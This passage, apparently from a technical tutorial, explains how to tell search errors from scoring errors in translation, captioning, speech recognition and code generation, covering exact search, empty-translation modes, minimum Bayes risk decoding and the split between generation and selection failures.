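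Some repairs interfered with each other. Correcting only the objects in the detector's list raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, but correcting the activities as well brought it down to 68.0%. Correcting only the activities gave 57.1%, slightly less than with no correction. These differences amount to about ten images in a thousand and could be chance, but Nushi and colleagues found individual cases that show how a correction can do harm. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After the workers corrected the list, the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a worse caption, about a person.

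A substitution experiment costs more than a comparison test. The full set of corrections and ratings cost $1,850, and people had to be able to understand and correct the output of every part. But the experiment measures how corrections affect quality, whereas the comparison test only detects a fault. Averaging over every order of repair would take even more work, because three parts give eight combinations of corrected and uncorrected output, and each further part doubles the number.

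### References that the system cannot produce

If the reference lies outside the candidate space, a search-error verdict is false, because no search could have returned the reference. This was a common problem in older translation systems, which built a sentence by replacing French phrases with English ones from a table. To keep the search manageable, these systems typically considered only the 20 most probable translations of each French phrase. *A Systematic Analysis of Translation Model Search Spaces* (Auli, Lopez and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of "problème", which had 288 possible translations in the table. "Challenge" was 25th, "obstacle" 44th and "dilemma" 105th, so the system could not use any of them, however well they fitted the sentence.

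Auli and colleagues introduced the term "induction error" for cases in which the candidate space doesn't contain a correct translation. They regard it as more fundamental than a model error, since no change to the probabilities can fix it. To test whether a system could produce a reference translation, they switched off the beam search's pruning and rejected every unfinished translation that did not match the beginning of the reference. If the system could not complete the sentence under these conditions, the reference was unreachable.

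In a test on 2,000 French sentences, raising the limit from 20 to 50 translations per phrase increased the number of reachable references by more than 30%, and removing the limit nearly tripled it. Even with no limit, most references were unreachable. Of the first twenty references that became reachable at a limit of 50, nine depended on a reasonable translation of the French phrase. Others depended on mistakes in the table, such as translating "la", meaning "the", as "their".

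Auli and colleagues acknowledge that requiring an exact match is too strict, because a single missing comma makes a reference unreachable. A system that can't produce the reference may still be able to produce an equally good translation. An unreachable reference is therefore a reason to look for another, for instance by making the smallest edit that lets the system produce it. Another system's output can also serve if it is a better translation. Auli and colleagues compared two very different types of translation system and found that each could produce between 96% and 99% of the other's chosen translations, after allowing for differences in how the systems treated unmatched words. They concluded that differences in performance came from the systems' scores and searches rather than from which translations each system could produce.

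Neural models that build text from word pieces can form almost any sentence, but their candidate spaces may still have limits, such as a maximum length or a required format. The captioning system's detector recognised only 1,000 words, and "guitar" was not among them, so the system failed to write a satisfactory caption for a picture that needed the word. Such cases should be counted separately from search failures and faulty objectives. The remedy is to enlarge the candidate space, but this makes the search harder and adds bad outputs that a faulty score may overrate.

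### Several good outputs

When an input has many good outputs, the verdict can depend on which one the team uses as the reference. Suppose a translation system returns a bad sentence to which its model assigns a probability of 0.10, while two equally good translations have probabilities of 0.12 and 0.06. The verdict is a search error if the team uses the 0.12 translation as the reference, and a scoring error if it uses the 0.06 translation. Both verdicts are correct, so a team that tried only one reference would miss the other fault.

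One can check this by collecting several references for each input, or at least for a sample of inputs, and scoring them all. If any reference scores higher than the output, there is a search error. If any reference is better than the output but scores no higher, there is a scoring error. Using only one reference per sentence tends to undercount search errors.

A scoring error also means something different when an input has many good outputs. Suppose ten good translations each have a probability of 0.06 and one bad translation has 0.10. The highest-scoring sentence is bad, so the score is at fault by the definition used here. Yet the model gives good translations a total probability of 0.60. Retraining may be unnecessary if the system can identify that the ten sentences mean the same thing and add up their probabilities. *Jam or Cream First* (2022), which studies translation models for sentences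 with several valid translations, concludes that understanding the biases of beam search requires a more sophisticated notion of search errors and model errors.

### Scores that depend on length or format

A score may favour an output for reasons unrelated to its content. Without an adjustment for length, for example, a short, incomplete translation can score higher than a complete one. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), shorter translations were the main reason that quality fell when the beam became very wide. Adjusting the score for length reduced this drop but did not eliminate it, and improved the best achievable quality for five of the eight language pairs.

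The comparison test counts such cases as scoring errors. This is accurate, but it can lead a team to collect more training data when a simple adjustment for length would help more. To check, the team can sort its scoring errors by the difference in length between the reference and the output. If the reference is longer in most of them, length is the likely cause. After adjusting the score, the team has to run the search again before repeating the test, because the old search used the unadjusted score.

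Format can have a similar effect. A recogniser trained on lower-case text without punctuation may give a very low probability to a reference transcript with capital letters and commas, even if every word is right. The same can happen when the reference has "twenty" and the recogniser normally writes "20". The team should convert the reference to the system's own format before scoring it, and include the end-of-sentence step in both scores. To measure the effect of format, it can rewrite the system's output in the reference's format, without changing the words, and score it again. If the score drops by as much as the original gap between the output and the reference, format alone may explain the verdict.

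### References that are not better

A reference that is no better than the output can produce a false scoring error, as with the misheard clip. This can happen even when the person who wrote the reference made no mistake, because, as Nushi and colleagues point out, the captions people like are often different from the captions people write.

Even a moderate number of these cases can distort a tally. Suppose a team examines 100 supposed errors, but in 20 of them the output is as good as the reference and has a higher score. Of the 80 real errors, 20 are search errors and 60 are scoring errors. Search causes 25% of the real errors, but the tally shows 20 search errors in 100, or 20%. If half of the supposed errors were false and the real ones split in the same proportion, the tally would show only 12.5%.

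To check whether the reference is better than the system's output, people can compare the two in random order without knowing which one came from the system. If they prefer the system's output or see no difference, the pair can't prove the kind of scoring error that the test records. It can still prove a search error if the reference scores higher and the system could have produced it, but fixing that error may not improve quality.

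## Measuring search error with exact search and bounds

The comparison test detects a search error only when the reference scores higher than the system's output, so it gives a lower bound on the number of search errors. To count them all, a team needs to know the highest score any output could reach. Exact search finds this maximum. Where exact search is too slow, faster methods can give upper and lower bounds on the maximum, and neither approach requires a reference output.

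### Limits above and below the maximum

The score of any known output is a lower bound on the highest score in the candidate space. Suppose the system's output scores −10, a longer search finds an output that scores −9, and a proof shows that no output can score above −8.5. The system has made a search error, and its output falls short of the maximum by between 1 and 1.5. If the longer search had found nothing better than −10, the shortfall would be between 0 and 1.5, and the bounds would not establish whether there was a search error.

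The simplest way to get a lower limit on the number of search errors is to search again with a wider beam, more time or different random choices. If the second search finds a higher-scoring output, the first search failed. The second search may also miss the maximum, so some errors can go uncounted. *Reflection-Window Decoding* (2025) uses this method to check greedy search in large language models. It compares the probability of the greedy text with that of the text found by beam search, because the most probable text is unknown.

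*When are likely answers right?* (2026) gives a short proof that beam search is exact, up to a fixed length, if the beam is wide enough that it never discards anything. But such a beam examines every possible sequence up to that length, which is impractical for all but the shortest texts.

Upper limits usually come from a relaxation, a version of the problem made easier by removing some requirement. One example comes from stereo vision, where a program estimates depth from two photographs taken side by side. Nearby objects shift more between the photographs than distant ones, so the program assigns a shift to every pixel. It tries to minimise an energy, so a low energy counts as a high score. The energy includes a penalty for each pixel that looks different from its match in the other photograph, and another wherever neighbouring pixels have different shifts.

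If the picture were a single row of pixels, the program could find the lowest energy exactly, in the same way that a route planner finds the shortest route. In a full picture each pixel also has neighbours above and below, and this method becomes impractical. But the energy of a depth map y can be written as R(y) + C(y), where R contains the penalties within rows, C contains the penalties within columns, and each contains half of the matching costs. The program can minimise each part exactly, and

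min [R(y) + C(y)] ≥ min R(y) + min C(y).

On the right-hand side, the rows and columns can have different shifts for the same pixel, which is impossible in a real depth map. This extra freedom can lower the total but never raise it, so the right-hand side is a lower bound on the energy. If the row and column shifts match at every pixel, the resulting map is optimal.

The lower bound may be loose at first, but moving costs between the two parts can tighten it. Suppose a pixel has two possible shifts, "near" and "far", with costs of 1 and 4 in the row part and 5 and 1 in the column part. The totals are 6 and 5, so the true minimum is 5, but adding the minimum of each part gives a bound of only 1 + 1 = 2. Moving 3 units of the cost of "near" from the column part to the row part changes the row costs to 4 and 4 and the column costs to 2 and 1. The totals don't change, but the bound rises to 4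 + 1 = 5.

Suppose the program returns a depth map with an energy of 1,020, the lower limit on the energy is 1,000, and the true depth map, measured with a laser, has an energy of 1,300. The comparison test shows a scoring error, since the true map has the higher energy. Because no map can have an energy below 1,000, the search also came within 20 of the optimum. Even a perfect search would return a map with an energy at least 280 below the true map's, so the team should work on the energy function.

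The same inequality lets an engineer build test problems with a known optimum. The engineer chooses a depth map, then sets the costs so that this map minimises both the row part and the column part. The map must then minimise the total energy, so any run that returns a higher energy has made a search error. Such problems may be easier than real ones because the same map minimises both parts, so a low error rate on them doesn't guarantee a low rate in practice.

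### Exact search in restricted models

Exact search is fast for some simple models. Tu and Gimpel (2019), in *Benchmarking Approximate Inference Methods for Neural Structured Prediction*, used such models to compare approximate searches with the true optimum. Their models labelled each word in a sentence, for example as a noun or a verb. The score depended only on individual labels and pairs of neighbouring labels, so the Viterbi algorithm could find the highest-scoring sequence of labels exactly.

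The researchers compared exact search with gradient descent, which improved the labels in small steps, and with neural networks trained to produce high-scoring labels directly. Exact search was the most accurate at finding names of people, places and organisations, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false names) of 87.2, compared with 86.1 for the best network and 84.4 for gradient descent. But the best network beat exact search at tagging parts of speech in tweets, by 89.9% to 89.2%, and at assigning grammatical categories, by 92.9% to 92.4%.

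A network can't find a higher score than the exact search, so its higher accuracy must have another cause. Tu and Gimpel suspect that one reason is its training, which rewarded correct labels as well as high scores. An approximate search can therefore be more accurate than an exact one, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well a search finds high scores.

### An exact search for neural translation

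In neural translation, every word depends on all the words before it, so the Viterbi algorithm doesn't apply. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne instead searched exactly using depth-first search, which follows one unfinished sentence as far as is useful before backing up to try another.

1. Run an ordinary beam search and record the log-probability of its translation as γ, the score to beat.
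2. Start with an empty sentence, whose running total is 0.
3. Consider each possible next word piece, beginning with the end-of-sentence marker, and add its log-probability to the running total.
4. If the new total is below γ, discard this beginning along with every sentence that starts with it.
5. If the total is still high enough and the sentence has not ended, return to step 3 with the longer beginning.
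6. If the sentence has ended and its total is higher than γ, save the sentence and raise γ to its total.
7. When no beginnings are left to try, the best sentence found so far has the highest score of all.

Step 4 is safe because adding a word can only lower a sentence's score. Each word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, which adds a negative number to the log-probability. Once a partial sentence scores below γ, every continuation of it will too.

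In the earlier speech recogniser example, a beam of width 2 returned "I love robots", with a probability of 0.200. The depth-first search can't discard "I love my" yet, because its probability of 0.35 is higher than that. But "I love my robots" has only 0.140, so the search can discard it and every longer sentence that starts with those words. The search keeps "I love machine", which has 0.25, and extends it to "I love machine learning", which has 0.225. This is the new best score, and it shows that the beam search made a search error.

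The amount of work depends on how probable the best sentence is. If γ corresponds to a probability of p, at most 1/p beginnings of any given length can be at least that probable, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The search is fast when the model strongly favours one sentence, and slow when the best sentence has a probability of one in a million. Trying the end-of-sentence marker first often raises γ early, which allows more pruning.

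### The empty translation

Stahlberg and Byrne used their search with a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, to translate 2,169 sentences from English news stories into German. The length ratio in the table is the length of the translations divided by the length of the references.

| Search | Search errors | BLEU | Length ratio | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
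| Greedy | 73.6% | 29.3 | 1.02 | 0.0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 57.7% | 30.3 | 1.00 | 0.0% |
| Exact | 0.0% | 2.1 | 0.06 | 51.8% |

Beam search missed the highest-scoring translation for more than half of the sentences, yet its translations were reasonable. Exact search eliminated these errors, but translation quality almost entirely disappeared, with an empty translation returned for more than half of the sentences. In the earlier split, the loss from search was therefore large and negative, meaning that the search errors improved the translations.

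An empty translation can score higher than a correct one because it involves only one choice, to stop immediately. If a model gives each of 20 correct words a probability of 0.8, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012. If the model gives stopping immediately a probability of 0.02, the empty translation scores higher, even though the probability of writing at least one word is 0.98.

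Beam search usually avoids the empty translation because it compares unfinished sentences of the same length. At the first step, it compares the probability of stopping with the probabilities of single opening words, which later words have not yet lowered. If ten opening words are each more probable than stopping, a beam of width 10 drops the empty translation. A much wider beam may keep it, and it can then end up more probable than the longer sentences, whose probabilities shrink as words are added. This helps explain why very wide beams harm translation, an effect known as the "beam search curse".

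Widening the beam was also an inefficient way to find the maximum. A beam of width 100 took ten times as long as one of width 10 but still had a search error rate of 53.6%. A team that saw so little change might have concluded that the narrower beam was already nearly perfect. The same caution applies to the speech recogniser's tally, because part of the evidence for its search was that doubling the beam width made little difference.

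Other types of network had the same problem to varying degrees. The empty translation had the highest score for 47.7% of sentences in a recurrent network, 41.2% in a convolutional one and 25.8% in a larger, highly optimised Transformer. Long sentences were worst affected, and in the main experiment the highest-scoring translation was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 word pieces. Even when the highest-scoring translation was not empty, beam search often missed it.

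### Fixing the length

Stahlberg and Byrne then tested whether length was the whole problem. They first required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence. Exact search no longer returned empty translations, but many of its translations were still far too short, at 0.3 to 0.5 times the length of the source. The model's preference for short translations therefore extended beyond the empty one.

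Next they limited exact search to translations of the same length as either the beam search's translation or the reference. They also tried length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of words.

Length normalisation breaks the pruning rule, because an average can rise as a sentence grows. Two words with log-probabilities of −2 each average −2, and adding a third with −0.1 raises the average to about −1.4. The researchers solved this by keeping a separate limit for each length. Suppose the beam search's translation averages −1 per word piece. To beat it, a translation with 15 word pieces, counting the end marker, must have a total above −15, while one with 20 must have a total above −20. Totals still only fall as words are added, so pruning against these limits is safe.

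The researchers stopped any constrained search that took longer than a day for one sentence. The constrained-search results cover 48.3% of the test set.

| Search | Score | BLEU | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, width 10 | Log-probability | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact | Log-probability | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Exact, same length as the beam's translation | Log-probability | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact, same length as the reference | Log-probability | 37.9 | 1.01 |
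| Beam, width 10 | Length-normalised | 36.3 | 1.03 |
| Exact | Length-normalised | 36.4 | 1.03 |

When the length was fixed, removing the search errors neither helped nor harmed. Length normalisation had a similar effect, bringing exact search and beam search within 0.1 BLEU of each other. Stahlberg and Byrne still regard normalisation as a workaround that leaves the fault in the model, partly because exact search on the normalised score fell 0.6 BLEU short of the 37.0 that plain beam search reached. That gap is small, and the test set includes only sentences that the search could finish in time. The table gives stronger evidence that the harm from exact search came mostly from comparing translations of different lengths.

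### Tasks with fewer correct answers

Not every task that uses these networks has the problem. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with grammar correction, using the same network architecture for both. A sentence with a grammatical mistake usually has only a few possible corrections but may have many good translations.

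To measure this difference, the researchers took sentences for which several people had written references. They counted the edits needed to turn one reference into another, averaged this count over all pairs, and divided by the average length of the references. The result was much higher for translation than for grammar correction.

Beam search made no search errors in grammar correction with beams wider than 10. In translation, it missed the highest-scoring output for more than 20% of sentences even at a width of 500, in all four language pairs tested. Translation quality peaked at a width of 4 and then dropped sharply, while grammar correction quality levelled off after a width of 10.

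Exact search also needed much less computation for grammar correction than for translation. Within 1,000 unfinished outputs, it finished nearly all the grammar correction sentences but only about half of the translations. Some translations took 100,000 or more. This fits the limit of 1/p, since the grammar model gave its best output an average probability of about 40%.

Within each task, too, sentences whose references differed more tended to have more search errors. But the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.24, so the number of acceptable answers is far from the only influence on search errors for any particular sentence. Grammar correction is also easier because most of the output is copied from the input.

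Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, studied a task that nearly always has a single answer. Given a word and a grammatical description, such as the German "Bruder" (brother) and "genitive plural", the system must produce the right form, "Brüder". They tested two types of model on 90 languages.

With the Transformer, greedy search missed the highest-scoring form in only 0.68% of cases, and a beam of width 10 always found it. Accuracy was 90.34% with greedy search and 90.37% with exact search. The empty string never had the highest score.

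The second model, a neural version of a hidden Markov model, was slightly less accurate with exact search (85.60%) than with greedy search (86.03%). The empty string had the highest score in 2.03% of cases, most of them from languages with little training data. For Zarma, a West African language with only 56 training examples, the empty string had the highest score in 81.25% of cases.

These results count against the theory that neural networks are inherently unsuited to generating language. Two other explanations, both from Forster and colleagues, remain possible: tasks like translation may have too many correct answers, or they may need more training data than anyone can collect. The Zarma result shows that a shortage of data alone can cause the problem, even when there is only one right answer.

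The speech-correction system described earlier is probably similar to grammar correction. It also has to turn a faulty sentence into a single correct one, which makes its low count of search errors easier to believe.

### The dispute over the most probable output

Stahlberg and Byrne saw the empty translations as a serious failure of the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that the fault lies instead in looking for the single most probable output. This output is called the mode, and searching for it is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding.

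They mainly argue that the mode can be a very unrepresentative output. They trained translation models between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, then drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence. The random samples resembled human references fairly well in length and word use, while beam search's translations tended to be too short. An empty translation appeared among the 1,000 samples for at most a third of the sentences, depending on the languages and the test set, and usually only once per sentence when it did. A model can therefore give the empty translation more probability than any other and still almost never sample it.

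Even the output of beam search appeared among the 1,000 samples for fewer than half of the English–German news sentences, and for fewer than one in ten of the Nepali and Sinhala sentences, which came from material unlike the training data. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the most probable translation accounts for so little of the total probability that choosing it is close to arbitrary.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, agree that a bad mode doesn't prove that the model is bad, and show that even a model that has learned its data perfectly can have one. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but a fraction ε of the training examples are noise, spread evenly over 10 bad outputs. Each good translation then has a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output has ε/10, so the mode is bad when ε is greater than 1/3.

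Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts, and the task is to write one. A good abstract is more probable than a bad one only if (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ > ε/10, so ε must be below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion is noise, the perfect model's most probable output is bad, but sampling from the model produces a bad abstract only once in a trillion draws.

This explains why the problem grows with the number of correct answers. It also fits results from a Chinese–English model, in which the probability of an empty translation fell slightly as source sentences got longer, but the probability of each good translation fell much faster.

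However, Yoshida and colleagues do not conclude that one should stop looking for probable outputs. They describe a perfect model of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake. A random story contains ten mistakes on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The most probable stories have no mistakes and are the best the model can produce, although each is extremely improbable. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that one should judge a model by its whole distribution, and does not dispute that the mode has low probability. It focuses on what causes bad modes and whether searching for probable outputs can be useful despite them.

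As a remedy, Yoshida and colleagues propose searching for the most probable output with some desired property, such as a given length. For one Chinese headline, the model's most probable translation was empty, with a log-probability of −7.91, or about 1 in 2,700. Among translations of 12 word pieces, the most probable was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at about 1 in 15,000. Across the sentences they examined, the most probable translation of a required length was nearly always fluent if that length was long enough. Exact search was feasible only up to 12 word pieces, so the finding may not hold for longer sentences.

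Part of this dispute is about what counts as "the score". If the score is the model's probability, then ranking an empty translation above a good one is a scoring error, whatever its cause. Stahlberg and Byrne would fix the error by improving the model, while Eikema and Aziz would keep the model and use its probabilities to compute a different score. The calculation with the noisy abstracts supports the second approach when there are many good answers, because better training alone could not remove the error unless the data were almost perfectly clean.

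### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

The alternative score that Eikema and Aziz recommend is how closely an output resembles the other outputs that the model considers likely. Choosing the output with the highest such score is called minimum Bayes risk decoding, and researchers used it in speech recognition as early as 2000. It needs a utility function u(y, h), which measures how good the output h would be if y were the correct answer. The system then chooses

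arg max Σ P(y | x) × u(y, h), over all h,

where the sum runs over every possible y. The model's probabilities take the place of a human reference.

Suppose a translation model gives only four outputs a nonzero probability. Let the utility of two sentences be twice the number of words they share, divided by the total number of words in both. Identical outputs have a utility of 1, and an empty output has a utility of 0 against any other output.

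| Output | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| the cat slept | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| the cat was asleep | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| a cat slept | 0.22 | 0.46 |

The empty output is the most probable but resembles no other output, so its expected utility is just its own probability. "The cat slept" gets 0.26 from itself, 0.24 × 4/7 from "the cat was asleep" and 0.22 × 4/6 from "a cat slept", for a total of 0.54. Each of the three good translations gains expected utility from its similarity to the other two, even though none of them is the most probable output.

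If u were 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the expected utility of each output would equal its probability, and the method would choose the mode. Seeking the most probable output therefore amounts to treating any translation that differs from the right answer as worthless, even if it differs by only one word.

A real system can't sum over every possible sentence, so Eikema and Aziz drew 30 random translations, scored each against all 30 and chose the one with the highest average. This makes the search approximate again, because the best translation may not be among the 30 and the averages are only estimates. Applying the comparison test to such a system requires comparing expected utilities, using the same samples for the reference and the output.

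METEOR scores on test data were mixed. METEOR measures how well a translation's words match those of a human reference.

| Translation | Beam search | One random sample | Minimum Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 34.9 | 20.5 | 31.5 |
| English to Nepali | 31.3 | 30.6 | 34.9 |
| Nepali to English | 17.2 | 12.8 | 16.6 |
| Average of all six directions | 28.6 | 22.4 | 28.8 |

Minimum Bayes risk was clearly better than beam search for translating into Nepali but clearly worse for translating into German. The comparison also somewhat favours minimum Bayes risk, because METEOR was both the utility and the measure of success. Beam search did better still, averaging 29.7, on models trained with label smoothing, a common way to discourage overconfident predictions. So the experiment shows that the models contain good information that the mode doesn't reflect, but not that minimum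 Bayes risk was the better choice overall in 2020.

In later work, Eikema and Aziz found that minimum Bayes risk decoding has no equivalent of the beam search curse. They also found that searching for probable outputs can help build a short list of promising candidates from which the method selects good outputs.

### Large language models

The translation models in these experiments are small and old by current standards. To see whether larger models have the same problem, Yoshida and colleagues adapted the depth-first search to versions of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters and ran it on 1,000 instructions. They believed these were the largest models anyone had searched exactly.

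| Model | Instructions for which the most probable response is empty |
|---|---|
| LLaMA, not trained to follow instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca, trained to follow instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco, trained to follow instructions | 7.7% |

Training on complete responses made the most probable response much less likely to be empty, but in some cases it was still a bad one. Alpaca's most probable response to 46 of the instructions was a marker meaning "no output", and Guanaco's was often a piece of the instruction. The instructions whose most probable response was empty were mostly open-ended, while those where plain LLaMA's was non-empty were mostly factual questions with a single answer. Translation and grammar correction differ in the same way.

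The percentages may be quite different for 2026 models, which are much larger and have been trained far more to follow instructions. They would also be hard to measure exactly. *Reflection-Window Decoding* points out that with vocabularies of tens of thousands of word pieces or more, finding the most probable text is intractable even for fairly short responses. For long responses, researchers have to rely on comparisons with longer searches.

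In practice, few people look for the most probable response. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, reports that beam widths of 2 to 5 are usually enough and that random sampling is now more common for open-ended text. Wang and colleagues recommend beam search for tasks with a predictable length, such as translation and summarisation, but warn that it tends to produce repetitive text.

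Modest beams still help in translation. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that, in translation systems built on language models, beam search with a width of 5 was slower than random sampling but gave consistently better translations. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) tested beam widths of up to 7 with NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, and Tower+, a language model adapted for translation. With NLLB-200, about half of 124 target languages benefited from the widest beam.

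Hirak and colleagues also looked at which languages gained most from a wider beam. Properties such as the amount of text available in a language and its typical word order explained about half of the variation in how much the probability of NLLB-200's translations rose, but less than a tenth of the variation in how much their quality rose. The quality measure, which counts matching strings of characters, may have missed some improvements. Still, the difference suggests that narrow beams can leave large search errors in some languages without a matching loss of quality.

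Changing the score can make a wider beam useful where it was harmful before. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) ran beam search with three language models, first ranking unfinished answers by the probability the model itself assigned them. Widening the beam from 1 to 4 barely changed the results for Qwen but lowered them by 5.4 percentage points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral. The paper then ranked the answers with a process reward model, a separate model that rates the steps of an answer, and left everything else unchanged. At the same width, the results rose by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral, so the fault lay in the score that had guided the beam.

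Minimum Bayes risk decoding has also done better with newer models than it did in the experiments of 2020. Jinnai (2025), in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, notes that it has outperformed beam search in many text tasks with modern language models. He tested it on speech recognition and speech translation in English and Japanese, mainly with the speech recogniser Whisper and its derivatives, and found it more accurate than beam search in most of the settings he tried.

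Minimum Bayes risk can help in speech recognition even though a clip normally has only one correct transcript. The most probable transcript is the one most likely to be right in every word, but a team usually wants as few wrong words as possible. Minimum Bayes risk with a utility that counts correct words optimizes for that directly.

The main limitation of minimum Bayes risk decoding is that it can usually choose only among responses the model has already generated. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) avoids this by converting the responses into a more structured form, in which the best answer can often be calculated directly. That answer need not match any generated response, and in the paper's experiments it outperformed ordinary minimum Bayes risk and other decoding methods.

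## Checking whether a good candidate was generated and whether it was chosen

A system that generates several candidates and returns one can fail because none of them is good, or because it returned a bad one when a good one was available. A team that can check every candidate afterwards can tell which happened on each task. The team doesn't need to know the highest possible score, and it often doesn't need a reference output.

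### One-shot accuracy, coverage and selected accuracy

Three measures describe such a system on a set of tasks:

- One-shot accuracy is the share of tasks that the system gets right with a single candidate.
- Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one of N candidates is correct.
- Selected accuracy is the share of tasks for which the candidate that the system returns is correct.

Tasks without a correct candidate are generation failures. Tasks with a correct candidate that the system did not choose are selection failures.

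Suppose a coding system writes 20 programs for each of 100 tasks, runs some tests on them, and returns one program per task. The team then checks all 2,000 programs with a separate, more thorough set of tests.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The system returned a correct program | 62 |
| The pool had a correct program, but the system returned a wrong one (selection failure) | 18 |
| The pool had no correct program (generation failure) | 20 |

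Selected accuracy is 62% and coverage is 62 + 18 = 80%. If one-shot accuracy is 50%, writing 20 programs instead of one has gained 12 percentage points out of a possible 30. Perfect selection would gain the other 18, but no selector could solve the remaining 20 tasks, because none of the programs written for them is correct.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the probability of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the system selects it if it exists. Here, coverage is 80% and selection works 77.5% of the time, so selected accuracy is 0.80 × 0.775 = 0.62, or 62%. If a better generator raised coverage by 10 points to 90% and selection kept working at the same rate, selected accuracy would rise by just under 8 points.

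A generation failure can also hide a fault in the selection. To check, the team can add a known correct program to each of the 20 pools that lack one and run the selection again. If the system still returns a wrong program for 8 of them, a better generator alone might not fix those 8 tasks. This is the comparison test with the correct program as the reference, so it also shows whether a generation failure is a search error. Selection failures need no such check if the system returns the highest-scoring candidate in its pool, because they are then all scoring errors.

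One large pool is enough to estimate coverage for smaller values of N. If c of the n programs in a pool are correct, a random subset of N programs contains at least one of them with probability

1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct programs in a pool of 50, a subset of 8 contains one about 30% of the time. Averaging this over all tasks gives the coverage.

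One-shot accuracy alone predicts coverage poorly because some tasks are much harder than others. In Iyengar's example, the small language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give a coverage of 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or about 96%. The actual solve rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding candidates from a second model, Gemma-7B, would help less than expected because it tends to fail on the same problems.

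### Dividing selection failures between the tests and the rule

Galanti and colleagues further divided selection failures into two kinds. In part of their study, the model that wrote the programs also wrote the tests for choosing between them. A method called CodeT then selected a program by grouping programs that behaved alike on the tests, rather than just counting how many tests each one passed.

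Either the tests or the rule can be at fault. Suppose a model writes three programs and three tests, and the third test expects an incorrect answer.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 (faulty) | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | fail | yes |
| B | pass | pass | fail | no |
| C | pass | pass | pass | no |

A rule that counts passes will choose C. A better rule might discount the third test and reject C, but no rule could use these results to tell A from B, because both programs pass and fail the same tests. Galanti and colleagues call a program's pattern of passes and failures its signature.

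To measure the two faults separately, they calculated the accuracy of a "signature oracle", an imaginary selector that always picks the best signature but can't distinguish programs that share it. In the example, it would guess between A and B and be right half the time. The rule that counts passes is never right, and a selector that knew the correct answer would always be right. The gap between the actual rule and the signature oracle measures aggregation failure, in which the rule misuses the test results. The gap between the signature oracle and coverage measures test-discrimination failure, in which the results lack the information needed to pick the correct program.

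The researchers applied this method to four benchmarks, generating up to 500 programs per task with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding model with 7 billion parameters. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ contain short functions, BigCodeBench has more complex instructions that require many different function calls, and LiveCodeBench contains recent programming problems. The first three columns come from the study, and the last is calculated by subtraction.

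| Benchmark | Selected accuracy | Aggregation failure | Test-discrimination failure | Generation failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 7.7% | 8.9% | 57.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 7.0% | 18.6% | 19.7% |

Aggregation failure ranged only from 4.3 to 7.7 points, while test-discrimination failure ranged from 5.4 to 18.6. The small differences may be noise. Separate sets of programs from the same 7B model differed by about 1.5 to 2.3 points in one-shot accuracy, and LiveCodeBench had only 175 tasks, so 13 or 14 tasks account for its whole aggregation failure. Noise is a much less plausible explanation for the large test-discrimination failure on BigCodeBench and the large number of LiveCodeBench tasks for which no correct program was generated.

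### Why BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench need different repairs

On BigCodeBench, the model wrote a correct program for about 80% of the tasks but often wrote no test that a wrong program would fail. A better selection rule could add at most 7.0 points, and better tests could add up to 18.6 more.

Another experiment on BigCodeBench supports this diagnosis. A compressed version of the same model generated 50 programs per task. CodeT reached 53.5% using tests the model wrote, while selection using some of the benchmark's tests reached 67.9%. Coverage was 76.4%, so the better tests recovered 14.4 of the 22.9 points lost in selection. The researchers had split the benchmark's tests into one part for selection and another for the final check, so few real users would have tests this good.

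Using a larger model to write the tests may not be enough. On MBPP+ and HumanEval+, replacing the 7B test writer with a 32B one changed selected accuracy by only 0.5 and 1.2 points, and the signature oracle's accuracy by 1.0 and 0.3 points. Galanti and colleagues conclude that the tests seem to leave out behaviours that would expose the wrong programs. If so, the fix is to write tests for those behaviours, such as the copy-then-update test that would have caught the faulty array program described earlier.

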